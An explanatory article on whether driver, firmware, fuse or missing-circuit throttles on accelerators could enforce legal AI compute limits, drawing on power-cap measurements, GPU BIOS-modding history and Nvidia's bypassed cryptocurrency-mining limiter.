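# Firmware and hardware throttles as a way to enforce limits on AI computing speed

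## What a speed limit on a chip is, and where it can be placed

A throttle is a mechanism that keeps a computer chip below the speed its circuits could reach. Ordinary devices have several. A laptop slows down when it gets hot, and a graphics card lowers its clock speed to stay within a power limit. In recent years, AI governance researchers have proposed also using throttles to enforce legal limits on computation. The proposals focus on accelerators, which are chips that specialize in highly parallel arithmetic and that AI companies use to train and run their models. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Some proposals would cap how much computation goes into a model; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, includes caps that the hardware itself would enforce. Others would cap how fast a finished model may run.

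Any such rule is hard to enforce against an owner who controls the chips. Suppose a company owns ten thousand accelerators and the law allows each of them to run at half its full speed. The company keeps the chips in its own building, its engineers control every computer around them, and lifting the limit would double its computing power without any new chips. A regulator can inspect the site and fine the company, but inspectors aren't there every day. What in the chip itself could stop the company from lifting the limit?

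*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that much work on chip security has aimed to protect users' secrets, whereas here the users themselves could be the attackers. An owner who wants more speed from his own accelerator already has the physical access that a data thief would first have to gain. He can also try again after every failure and risk ruining a few chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that firms don't typically design the security hardware in commercial products to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

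### The parts that set the speed

Four parts of an accelerator determine how fast it works. Two of them are the arithmetic units, which multiply and add, and the clock, a signal that paces them by ticking a billion or more times per second. Each unit completes a fixed number of operations per tick, so the chip's peak rate, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is the number of units multiplied by the operations per tick and the ticks per second.

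Memory holds the model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. The arithmetic units can't use a weight until it reaches them from memory, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so several chips split it between them and exchange results over the links that connect them. The rate at which those links carry data is called interconnect bandwidth.

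Nvidia (2025) reported in slides for the Hot Chips conference that its Blackwell Ultra accelerator has a peak rate of 15 petaFLOP/s (15 thousand trillion operations per second) on 4-bit numbers, 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of up to 8 terabytes per second, and links that carry 1.8 terabytes per second. A throttle could usefully act on any of these figures except the size of the memory. A slower clock or fewer working units would lower the peak rate. A narrower path to memory, or slower links, would slow every program that spends its time waiting for data, without changing the peak rate.

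### Prefill and decode

The part that limits a program's speed depends on the program, and a language model puts two different loads on a chip. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) are available from the start, so the chip processes them in parallel and uses each weight it fetches many times. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, and it must finish each token before starting the next. At each step it has to read the weights from memory again, along with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound, which means that arithmetic limits its speed, and decode as memory-bound. The paper adds that the links between chips also matter in decode. Because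 the chips exchange small messages very often, the delay on each message matters more than the volume of data the link can carry.

Measurements support this split between prefill and decode. *FlexLLM* (2026) ran a small Llama model on Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, and had it read and then generate about a thousand tokens. The arithmetic units were busy during prefill, but during decode their use dropped sharply and memory bandwidth became the main limit. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) compared GPUs with a rack of chips from Groq, a company whose design relies on large, fast on-chip memory. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the GPUs reached up to 41 times the Groq rack's throughput in prefill, but the Groq rack took a quarter of the GPUs' time per token in decode.

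Idle arithmetic units still draw power during decode, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), so a chip's electricity use is an unreliable measure of how much arithmetic it is doing.

### Peak rate, achieved rate and total computation

The peak rate is the figure on the chip's specification sheet. The achieved rate is the speed a particular program reaches on the chip. Total computation is the achieved rate added up over time and over all the chips used for the job.

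Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, relate the peak to the achieved rate through a standard formula, the roofline model:

$$\text{achieved rate} \le \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

Here $P$ is the peak rate, $B$ is the memory bandwidth, and $I$, the arithmetic intensity, is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it reads or writes. If $I$ is below $P/B$, memory bandwidth limits the program's speed. For Blackwell Ultra, the figures above give a $P/B$ of 1,875 operations per byte.

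When a chip runs decode for a single user with weights stored as 4-bit numbers, each weight occupies half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, or about four operations per byte. A memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second therefore limits the chip to 32 trillion operations per second, roughly 0.2% of its peak. Halving the memory bandwidth would halve the speed at which the answer arrives, but the user would notice no change if only the peak rate were halved.

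Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. A batch of a hundred users would raise the bound to about a fifth of the peak. This figure is optimistic because it leaves out the key-value cache. Each conversation has its own cache, as Patel and Singh stress, so batching doesn't reduce that traffic. They put the cache of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 42.9 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, against 140 gigabytes for the weights in 16-bit form. With four such conversations in a batch, the chips read more cache than weights.

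Lawmakers have set thresholds on both total operations and operations per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example of each. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, covered clusters that had fast networking and could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. A cluster at the US threshold running at full speed would reach the EU threshold in $10^5$ seconds, or about 28 hours. At a fifth of that speed, it would take just under six days. A cluster limited only by a throttle can therefore still reach any total if it runs for long enough.

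Limits on the three quantities also require different mechanisms. A designer can cap the peak rate by leaving out compute units or holding down the clock speed, without counting anything. A cap on an achieved rate, such as tokens per second, requires a meter. A cap on a total requires a meter and a record that survives a power cut. Some designs combine the meter and record with a usage allowance, a signed permission for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows until it gets another. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement against a hostile owner because Nvidia made them for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them.

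### Four places for a limit

A speed limit can be placed in the driver, in signed firmware, or in fuses, or designers can limit the chip by leaving out the circuitry it would need to run faster. These options are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Place | Who can change it | Can the vendor update it after sale? | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The owner | Yes, though the owner can refuse the new version | An edited, replaced or outdated driver |
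| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the vendor's signing key | Yes, once someone installs the update | A flaw in the signed code or in the check, a leaked key, an old signed version without the limit |
| Fuses | Nobody, once set | No, except perhaps to blow more of them | Physical work on the silicon, or software that can override the fuse |
| Circuitry never built | Nobody | No | Other circuits, or other chips, that do the same work |

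**The driver** is software on the host computer that lets programs use the chip. Nvidia publishes the source code of the driver's kernel modules, the parts that run inside the Linux operating system, and explains to owners how to compile and install their own build. Chips from the Blackwell generation onward work only with these open modules. A competent programmer who found a speed limit in them could delete it and recompile, and anybody could then copy the altered driver to other machines.

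**Signed firmware** runs on the card itself. The vendor signs each release with a secret key, the chip holds what it needs to check the signature, and a release with even one altered instruction fails the check. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how this works on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A small security processor starts first, from code in read-only memory. It checks and starts the next piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the firmware that manages the GPU. The kernel developers' page on *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the family of small controllers inside these GPUs, lists power management among their tasks. On the older Ampere generation, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, power management data sits in protected memory that only the most privileged signed code can access.

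Nouveau, an open-source project to replace Nvidia's driver, gives some idea of how much control this takes away from outsiders. Larabel (2017), in *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*, reported that Nouveau's control over the clock on those cards was quite limited because Nvidia had not released the signed firmware for power management. The patches were useful only where the GPU didn't control its own fans. According to Phoronix's *Nouveau Patches Posted For Running On NVIDIA GSP-RM Firmware*, clock control on later cards moved from the open driver into Nvidia's firmware. Nouveau's status page now marks clock changes as working on the newest generations, but Nvidia's code makes the changes, within whatever limits Nvidia wrote into it.

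Firmware attracts policy writers because a vendor can revise it on chips already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support a usage allowance within a year if they have three features: firmware verification, secure memory that keeps its contents without power, and rollback protection, which stops the chip from accepting older releases. The H100 appears to have all three. Rollback protection matters more here than on a phone, whose owner wants the latest security fix, because the owner of a throttled accelerator has reason to refuse the fix and keep the vulnerable release. CNAS considers the usage allowance a partial solution, since a chip that needs regular renewals gives the vendor a way to force updates.

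Some limits could also be changed without forging a signature. The kernel documentation describes settings on Hopper and Blackwell, including the configuration of the links between chips, that can change without a firmware update. A limit stored as such a setting is only as strong as the rule about who may change it. Advocates of firmware enforcement tend to make modest claims about its strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes it as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work and does not claim perfect security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates firmware-based allowances as easy to roll out but low in security.

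**Fuses** are one-time switches in the silicon that the factory sets and software cannot reset. Vendors commonly use them to sell one design at several speeds, with part of the circuitry switched off in the cheaper versions. HWCooling's *Blackwell*, an analysis of Nvidia's consumer cards, reports that the RTX 5090, for example, ships with 170 of the full chip's 192 processing blocks active. Fuses can also store data. On the H100, the whole chain of signature checks depends on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. The weak point is how the chip reads the fuse. If a circuit copies the fuse's value to a register that software can overwrite, the limit is really a firmware limit. If the fuse cuts off the restricted circuitry directly, the owner has to alter the silicon, one chip at a time, to remove the limit.

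**Circuitry that was never built** cannot be unlocked by any key, patch or physical attack. According to HWCooling, each processing block in the same consumer chips has 128 units for 32-bit arithmetic and only two for 64-bit arithmetic, so 64-bit work runs at 1/64 of the 32-bit rate. The owner can do the job differently, for instance by assembling a 64-bit result from many 32-bit operations, or buy more chips. If the designers left out the wrong thing, or the rule changes, the vendor has to produce a new chip, which takes years.

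### Two tests for any limit

Whether the limit holds against a chip's owner depends on how much the owner will spend to defeat it and how much they fear being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* borrows a scale with three levels of attacker: those who spend little and strongly fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend very heavily and don't care who knows. A signed-firmware limit might be enough for a cloud company that could lose its licence, but useless against a hostile government. Ansari argues that the right standard for treaties is tamper-evident hardware, on which an inspector can find traces of interference, because tamper-proof hardware is not achievable. Tamper evidence would help only against attackers who fear exposure.

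The other test is whether the limit slows the work it was meant to slow. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, for example, could fail either by not slowing mining or by slowing video games, which it was meant to leave alone.

A limit can do well on one test and badly on the other. Nobody can restore the missing 64-bit units, but their absence would barely slow a language model, which runs on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A driver setting that halved memory bandwidth would slow every memory-bound step of decode, but the owner could remove the limit by installing a different driver.

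## Power caps, clock limits and modified BIOS: the throttles that graphics cards already have

A GPU slows itself down all the time because its circuits can run faster than its power supply and cooler can sustain. Sensors measure the card's temperature and power draw, and a controller compares the readings with a target. If the card draws too much power, the controller lowers the clock speed and voltage until the draw is back under the target. When the readings allow, it raises both again. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) describes these automatic clocks as performance-oriented, meaning they go as high as power and temperature allow.

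Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line program administrators use to manage its GPUs, lists what can slow a GPU's clock. Usually, an algorithm lowers the clock because the card has exceeded its power cap. A similar algorithm responds to temperature. If the chip still gets too hot, or the server's power supply sends an emergency signal, a hardware mechanism cuts the core clock to half or less. The card records, in microseconds, how long each cause has slowed it. An inspector might find that record useful but would have to read it through the owner's software.

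An administrator can set a power limit in watts, lock the core or memory clock at a chosen frequency, and on some cards set a target temperature. The power limit must fall within a range that the card reports from its firmware. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, adds a setting that shifts the core clock for a given voltage. It accepts only negative values, so an administrator can use it to slow the card but not to speed it up.

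All of these settings require administrator rights on the host computer, so ordinary users of a shared server can't change them by default. According to Nvidia's *Device Commands*, the administrator can waive this requirement for some functions until the driver next restarts. The owner of the computer is the administrator or employs one, so only the maximum in the firmware limits the owner's choice of settings.

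### How much speed a power cap takes away

Suppose the vendor lowered that maximum to enforce a speed limit. The standard approximation, which *GreenLLM* (2025) uses, is that a chip's power draw depends on its voltage $V$ and clock frequency $f$:

$$P \propto V^2 f$$

A slower clock lets the chip work at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls in step with the frequency, power varies with the cube of the frequency, and halving the power leaves

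$$\frac{f_{\text{new}}}{f_{\text{old}}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.79$$

Cutting the card's power by half still leaves it with 79% of its clock speed, so a power cap is better suited to saving electricity than to slowing the chip down. To halve the clock speed, the vendor would have to cut the power to an eighth, or 88 watts on an accelerator rated at 700.

Real chips can't get that low, because part of their power draw doesn't depend on the clock. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's H200, a data-centre accelerator rated at 700 watts. When they cut its core clock speed by a factor of five, power fell only by a factor of about 1.5, compared with the factor of 125 that the cube law would have predicted.

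The effect of a power cap also depends on the program. Ma and colleagues ran five language models of about 4 billion parameters each under caps from 280 to 700 watts, with one to 32 answers in progress at once. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards and lowered each card's cap from 600 to 300 watts in 100-watt steps. For comparison, the hardware site TechPowerUp reported a test in which the Korean publication Quasar Zone ran five games on an RTX 4090 limited to 60% of its normal power.

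| Card and work | Change in the cap | Speed loss by the cube law | Measured speed loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, games | 450 to 270 W | 16% | about 8% | TechPowerUp |
| H200, one short answer at a time | 700 to 280 W | 26% | under 2% | Ma and colleagues |
| H200, many long answers at once | 700 to 280 W | 26% | up to 44% | Ma and colleagues |
| RTX PRO 6000, one reasoning problem at a time | 400 to 300 W | 9% | 68% | Luo and colleagues |

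A cap only has an effect when it is below the power the card would otherwise draw, which explains part of the mismatch. TechPowerUp had measured the RTX 4090 at around 340 watts in games, so the 270-watt cap removed about a fifth of the power in use. Under the cube law, a cut of that size should reduce performance by 7%, close to the result. The H200 drew only 150 to 215 watts while generating one short answer at a time, below even the lowest cap, because its arithmetic units were mostly idle until data arrived from memory. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) likewise found that a 400-watt cap made almost no difference to decode on Nvidia's older H100.

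When a model is generating many long answers at once, each step has to read a growing key-value cache. Under this load, the H200 drew close to 700 watts on the models with conventional attention, and the 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44%. Prefill also uses a lot of power. The same cap on the same type of card could therefore leave one operator's output unchanged and cut another's by almost half, depending on how many users they serve and how long the answers are.

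On the RTX PRO 6000 cards, throughput on reasoning problems stayed at about 48 tokens per second with caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts, but dropped by a factor of 3.1 at 300 watts. When Luo and colleagues had the same cards serve four chat requests per second, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy use per token, so throughput fell by less than power did. A regulator who wanted to slow these cards by a third would have trouble finding the right cap, and the same cap would slow other workloads by a different amount.

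Neither experiment establishes how a large AI company's servers would respond. Ma and colleagues used one GPU and a software mode that leaves the GPU idle between steps while the host computer launches the next one. They expect more efficient software to remove these idle periods and raise the power draw towards the cap. A power cap might therefore slow the most skilled operators more than these figures suggest.

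Limiting the clock directly would work better for prefill, because prefill slows down with the clock. But it would do little to slow most decoding of short answers. In decode, Ma and colleagues locked the H200's core clock at 780 MHz, about 40% of the highest setting, and in most cases lost around 1% of throughput or less on answers of about a thousand tokens. They recommend this as a way to save energy.

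Power caps have two further weaknesses. The first is that they're somewhat loose. KitGuru's *Palit RTX 5090 GameRock Review* measured just under 620 watts in a game on a card rated at 575 watts. The second is that an owner can try to get more computation from each watt. Quasar Zone also ran its RTX 4090 at a reduced voltage and again lost little performance. Because power rises with the square of the voltage, a chip that stays stable at a lower voltage can run a faster clock within the same cap. The same cap would also allow more computation with each new chip generation that does more arithmetic per watt.

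### Editing the BIOS, and Nvidia's answer

Gamers were trying to get past these limits long before anyone proposed using them for AI governance. The video BIOS, stored in a memory chip on the card, contains the maximum power limit, and owners could edit it until 2014. Hobbyists changed clock speeds, voltages, fan behaviour and temperature limits. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023), raising the power limit improved performance more than raising the clock setting, because it let the card stay at its highest frequencies for longer.

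Nvidia blocked modified firmware starting with the GeForce 900 series in 2014, by adding a security processor to the chip that stops the card from starting with firmware Nvidia hasn't authorized. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* says the change hurt counterfeiters, who could no longer make a cheap card identify itself as an expensive one. The change also stopped hobbyists from running firmware they had modified.

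The same check caused Nouveau's trouble with clock speeds. The cards start slow and stay slow without Nvidia's signed firmware. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken*, this is why the older GTX 700 series remained the one Nouveau supported best for years. A limit designed this way is harder to remove than a cap on a card that starts fast, because an attacker has to get the chip to accept new firmware and can't just block or delete the limiter.

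In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released tools that got around part of the protection. TechPowerUp reported that owners of cards up to the RTX 20 series could again install a BIOS they had edited. Owners of newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, could install only a BIOS signed by Nvidia, but it could be one made for a different card. The developer of one tool had wanted to install a BIOS with a 1,000-watt limit on his own RTX 4090, but Nvidia's installation program had blocked it because the board didn't match. Tom's Hardware reported that this developer doubted whether an edited BIOS would work at all.

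TechPowerUp examined both tools and found only a few changes to Nvidia's own installation program, so at least some of the checks had evidently been in software on the owner's computer, where the owner could remove them. Users lost the warranty and risked installing a wrong BIOS that would leave the card unable to start. A gamer with one card might lose a few hundred or a couple of thousand dollars, but a company with ten thousand accelerators could test the change on one of them first.

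The RTX 4090 case shows a problem that a legal speed limit would have to solve. A valid signature proves that Nvidia produced the firmware, but firmware for a card with a much higher limit can also have a valid signature. A vendor that sells one chip design at two speeds signs firmware for both, and a customer who bought the slow version may try to install the fast version's firmware. To prevent this, the chip itself would need to check that the firmware was made for it, for example by comparing it with an identity stored in fuses.

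### Two cards for China

After US export rules barred the RTX 4090 from China, Nvidia produced the RTX 4090D, which has 14,592 cores, about 11% fewer than the original, and an official maximum power draw of 425 watts. TechPowerUp reported that in the first review, the Chinese publication Expreview raised one model's clock by 200 MHz before software restrictions blocked further increases.

Asus then sold a model with a higher power limit, which the Hong Kong site HKEPC found could be raised to 600 watts with Asus's own utility, according to Tom's Hardware. The FPS Review's *Overclocked ASUS RTX 4090D Seen Surpassing Reference Edition RTX 4090* reported that the card narrowly beat the benchmark scores of a reference RTX 4090 when set to its maximum power limit. The same article said that most RTX 4090D models didn't allow overclocking, so the 600-watt limit was specific to the Asus card, though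 later coverage sometimes attributed it to the RTX 4090D in general.

More power didn't always help much. Expreview tested a Zotac model with a 530-watt limit and got only 3.7% more performance from it, according to TechPowerUp. No model restored the missing cores, but they were only a ninth of the total, and on the Asus card a faster clock made up for them in benchmarks.

The RTX 5090D followed in January 2025 with the same number of cores and clock speeds as the RTX 5090, so Nvidia could not rely on missing hardware to limit its performance. Instead, it reportedly used a lock that slowed AI work. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* also reported that owners couldn't change the power limit. The evidence for this is a single post on the Chinese forum Chiphell from before the card went on sale. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted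 With Crypto And AI Locks* relied on the same post.

Overclockers soon ran RTX 5090Ds far above their normal power. Tony Yu, general manager of Asus China, cooled one with liquid nitrogen and reached 3.4 GHz at about 1,000 watts, compared with a default of 575. This raised its graphics benchmark scores by up to 16%. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* reports that he first physically modified the board, probably by changing the circuit that measures current. Such a change makes the card underestimate its power draw, so the controller still enforces the limit in Nvidia's unmodified firmware, but it does so using a false reading.

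Team OGS overclocked an RTX 5090D to 3,650 MHz without having to defeat the firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's nerfed China-edition RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.6GHz* reports that the team used a special BIOS from Nvidia with a 2,000-watt limit, which only some of the world's top overclockers can get. Nvidia, which holds the signing key, had made an exception for them. If that BIOS leaked and other cards accepted it, many more owners could use it.

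The same team later passed 4 GHz. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D hits record 4 GHz in impressive OC mod* explains that the card derives its clocks from a 27 MHz reference signal, which the team replaced with an external 28.7 MHz signal. Every clock on the GPU then ran 6.3% faster. This could matter for governance designs that measure a chip's speed against a clock on the board, because the owner can speed up that clock too. KitGuru noted that the record came from a light computing task that allows unusually high frequencies.

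Liquid nitrogen is impractical for cooling a data centre, but some of the extra speed it allows is possible with water cooling. HWBOT (2026), a site that ranks overclocking results, lists a water-cooled special-edition RTX 5090D running at 3,447 MHz and 57 °C in August 2026. That is roughly 1,000 MHz above the standard boost clock.

These records are consistent with the claim that an ordinary owner can't raise the limit with ordinary software. Setting them required a rebuilt board, a replacement clock signal or Nvidia's help, usually on a model made for overclocking. They weren't tests of AI performance, so they don't show whether extra power gets around the lock on AI work. A power limit of this kind would probably stop most gamers, but it would be much less reliable against an owner with a workshop and a reason to modify many boards.

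### Speed that the buyer hasn't paid for

For decades, IBM has sold slower mainframes for less money to customers who will accept them. A machine may contain more processors than the customer has paid for, and on many models IBM also offers the active processors at several reduced speeds. If the customer later buys more capacity, IBM authorizes the change and the machine's internal code turns on the added capacity, often while the machine keeps running.

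Intel On Demand, introduced with Intel's 2023 server processors, leaves some of a chip's circuits inactive until the buyer pays for them. These circuits speed up particular jobs, such as compression and encryption. The processor checks a signed licence, stores it in its own memory and makes the feature available after a restart. The design is close to that of a usage allowance, except that the licence unlocks a feature instead of an amount of computation.

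IBM's contracts, service and software fees help enforce the limits on its mainframes. IBM licenses the internal code to its customers and forbids them to use capacity they haven't bought. A bank that runs its payments on a mainframe depends on IBM for repairs and updates, and would risk losing them by making an unauthorized change. Many software fees also rise with the machine's capacity or how much of it is used. Customers must submit usage reports to get the lower rates, and IBM can audit them. A customer who secretly unlocked a faster processor would avoid the upgrade fee but might owe higher software fees.

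Often the customer doesn't want the extra speed. He chose the smaller machine to keep his software bill down, and he can legally buy more capacity when he needs it. Breaking the lock makes sense only if it costs less than the upgrade, counting the risk of a lawsuit and the loss of support, which limits how much effort an attack is worth.

An AI company under a legal speed limit would be in a different position, because it has paid for the whole chip and can't buy an upgrade at any price. Secretly running faster would be worth even more if its competitors were under the same limit. Its chip vendor might also sell more accelerators if customers knew that the government's limit was easy to remove, whereas IBM loses money when a customer unlocks a processor without paying. Contracts and audits could still work on a cloud company that needs repairs, updates and next year's chips, but they would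 do little to restrain a buyer who bought smuggled chips and never expected support.

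## 2021–2022: Nvidia's limiter against cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to get one. Nvidia responded with a throttle meant to slow mining without affecting games. Over the next 15 months, miners recovered some of the lost speed and then, on most cards, all of it. Nvidia dropped the throttle in October 2022, after mining on graphics cards had almost ended.

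Ethereum was the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards. Its network relied on proof of work, in which miners competed to find a number that, combined with the next block of transactions and put through a fixed calculation, gave a result below a target. Miners could find such a number only by guessing. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it can check per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

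Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, describes the calculation step by step. The card turns each guess into a 128-byte value and uses that value to pick a place in a dataset of several gigabytes. It reads the data stored there, mixes it in, and uses the result to pick the next place. After 64 rounds it shortens the result to 32 bytes and compares it with the target. If each read fetches 128 bytes, a card with memory bandwidth $B$ can't exceed

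$$\text{hash rate} \le \frac{B}{64 \times 128 \text{ bytes}}$$

Real cards come very close to this bound. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, the hardware blogger niconiconi measured a memory bandwidth of 1,355 gigabytes per second on the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia made for miners. The formula gives 165 MH/s for that bandwidth, and Xing lists the card at 164 MH/s.

Mining speed was therefore limited by memory bandwidth, like decode for a single user. Nvidia could have slowed mining by reducing that bandwidth, but games need it too. The company instead chose workload detection, which identifies the kind of program running so that only some programs are slowed.

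### The first limiter and driver 470.05

The limiter first appeared on the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021. A week earlier, the Nvidia blog post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) had announced that the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half.

Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" connected the driver, the chip and the BIOS, so the limit wasn't just in the driver, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the design checked the signatures of both the driver and the BIOS, so an altered version of either should have failed.

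Nvidia didn't say which attributes it meant, but two of the checks became known. Smith reports that the driver checked the width of the card's connection to the host computer. Miners often attach many cards to one computer through narrow connections, because mining sends very little data to the host, while a gamer's card normally gets the full width. The other check was apparently for a monitor. Miners got around it with dummy display plugs, a trick that *New NBMiner Update Reportedly Enables Better Mining Performance For LHR-limited NVIDIA Cards* calls the best-known failure of the RTX 3060's limiter. Both checks relied on how the owner had set up the card, which the owner could change cheaply, rather than on the program it was running.

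Starting with a new card helped Nvidia because every driver that supported the RTX 3060 contained the limiter, leaving miners with no older version to go back to. Nvidia's earlier RTX 30 cards were already in use without a limit, and adding one afterwards would have caused an uproar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

Nvidia lost this advantage within three weeks. In March 2021 it released driver 470.05 to software developers and people who test early versions of Windows. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase found that an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with it. Nvidia confirmed that the driver included code for internal development that removed the limiter "in some configurations", and withdrew the driver. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Re-Enables LHR On Its Graphics Cards With New Driver* later reported that an RTX 3060 mined at 46 MH/s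 without the limiter and 25 MH/s with it.

By then other websites had copies. The driver also had a valid Nvidia signature with no expiry date, so the cards would keep accepting it. As with the BIOS files that hobbyists moved from one RTX 4090 to another, checking signatures didn't keep out software that Nvidia didn't want on the card. Only rollback protection on the card itself could have revoked the driver, and miners had good reason to refuse an update that added it.

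The damage was limited because driver 470.05 was for Windows, whereas industrial miners mostly used Linux, and because the check on the connection to the host still worked. Tom's Hardware added that some miners also seemed to need a modified BIOS, though its own test card didn't. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 at full speed could earn about $5 a day in profit.

### Lite Hash Rate

In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Because these models had first been sold without the limit, manufacturers labelled the new boxes "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Cards people already owned kept their full hash rate. TechRadar's *The light hash rate Nvidia RTX 3080 is real* reported that new RTX 3060s would also get the improved limiter. Nvidia's top model, the RTX 3090,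 stayed unlimited, according to PCWorld.

The new cards used revised chips, as Wccftech reported. HEXUS pointed out that Nvidia's post didn't explain how the LHR limiter worked or mention that it had changed. New chips would at least have let Nvidia solve the problem of driver 470.05, because a driver has to recognize the chip it controls and 470.05 predated the revised chips. Nvidia couldn't do the same for the RTX 3060s it had already sold.

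### How miners got the speed back

Mining software partly bypassed the limiter on LHR cards less than three months after their release. In August 2021, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised the cards' hash rate from 50% of full speed to as much as 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* reported an increase from 30 to 40.5 MH/s on the RTX 3060 Ti.

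NBMiner left the limiter on. According to KitGuru, users chose what share of the card's full mining rate to aim for, and the developer recommended 68%. The Chinese-language site UNIKO's Hardware reported that, in a test, HKEPC ran an RTX 3080 Ti at 69% without trouble, but at 70% the driver detected the mining and slowed the card.

The limiter failed because it needed a detection threshold, and once miners had found that threshold by trial and error, they could stay just below it. A stricter threshold would have restricted mining somewhat more, but it might also have slowed other programs that use memory heavily. UNIKO's Hardware reported that the bypass failed with one version of Nvidia's driver but worked with others, so miners could choose a different version.

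Another mining program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The limiter slowed Ethereum mining but didn't prevent the owner from using the idle part of the card for other work. The second currency could be less profitable than Ethereum and still be worth mining.

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The group claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data, including chip schematics and the source code of drivers and firmware, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* reported that Nvidia confirmed the theft of intellectual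 property.

The group first demanded that Nvidia remove the LHR limiter with a firmware update. It also claimed to be selling a bypass, though Sims said in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that this might be a bluff. According to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*, the group changed its demand on 1 March, threatening to publish Nvidia's chip designs unless Nvidia made all its drivers open source by 4 March. Nvidia kept the limiter for another seven months.

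This kind of theft can undermine any limit that depends on hidden detection rules, because a miner who knows exactly what the driver looks for can write a program that doesn't match those rules. A signature scheme, by contrast, can remain secure after its source code is published, as long as the signing key stays secret. It isn't publicly known whether anyone used the stolen data to defeat the LHR limiter.

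NiceHash, a mining company, released the full bypass on 7 May 2022. Its QuickMiner program returned most LHR cards to 100% of their speed. NiceHash didn't explain how, so it is unclear which part of the design failed. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested that the company kept the method secret so that Nvidia couldn't fix the flaw. The program ran only on Windows at first, and it worked only for Ethereum's algorithm. KitGuru noted that the limiter still blocked other mining algorithms.

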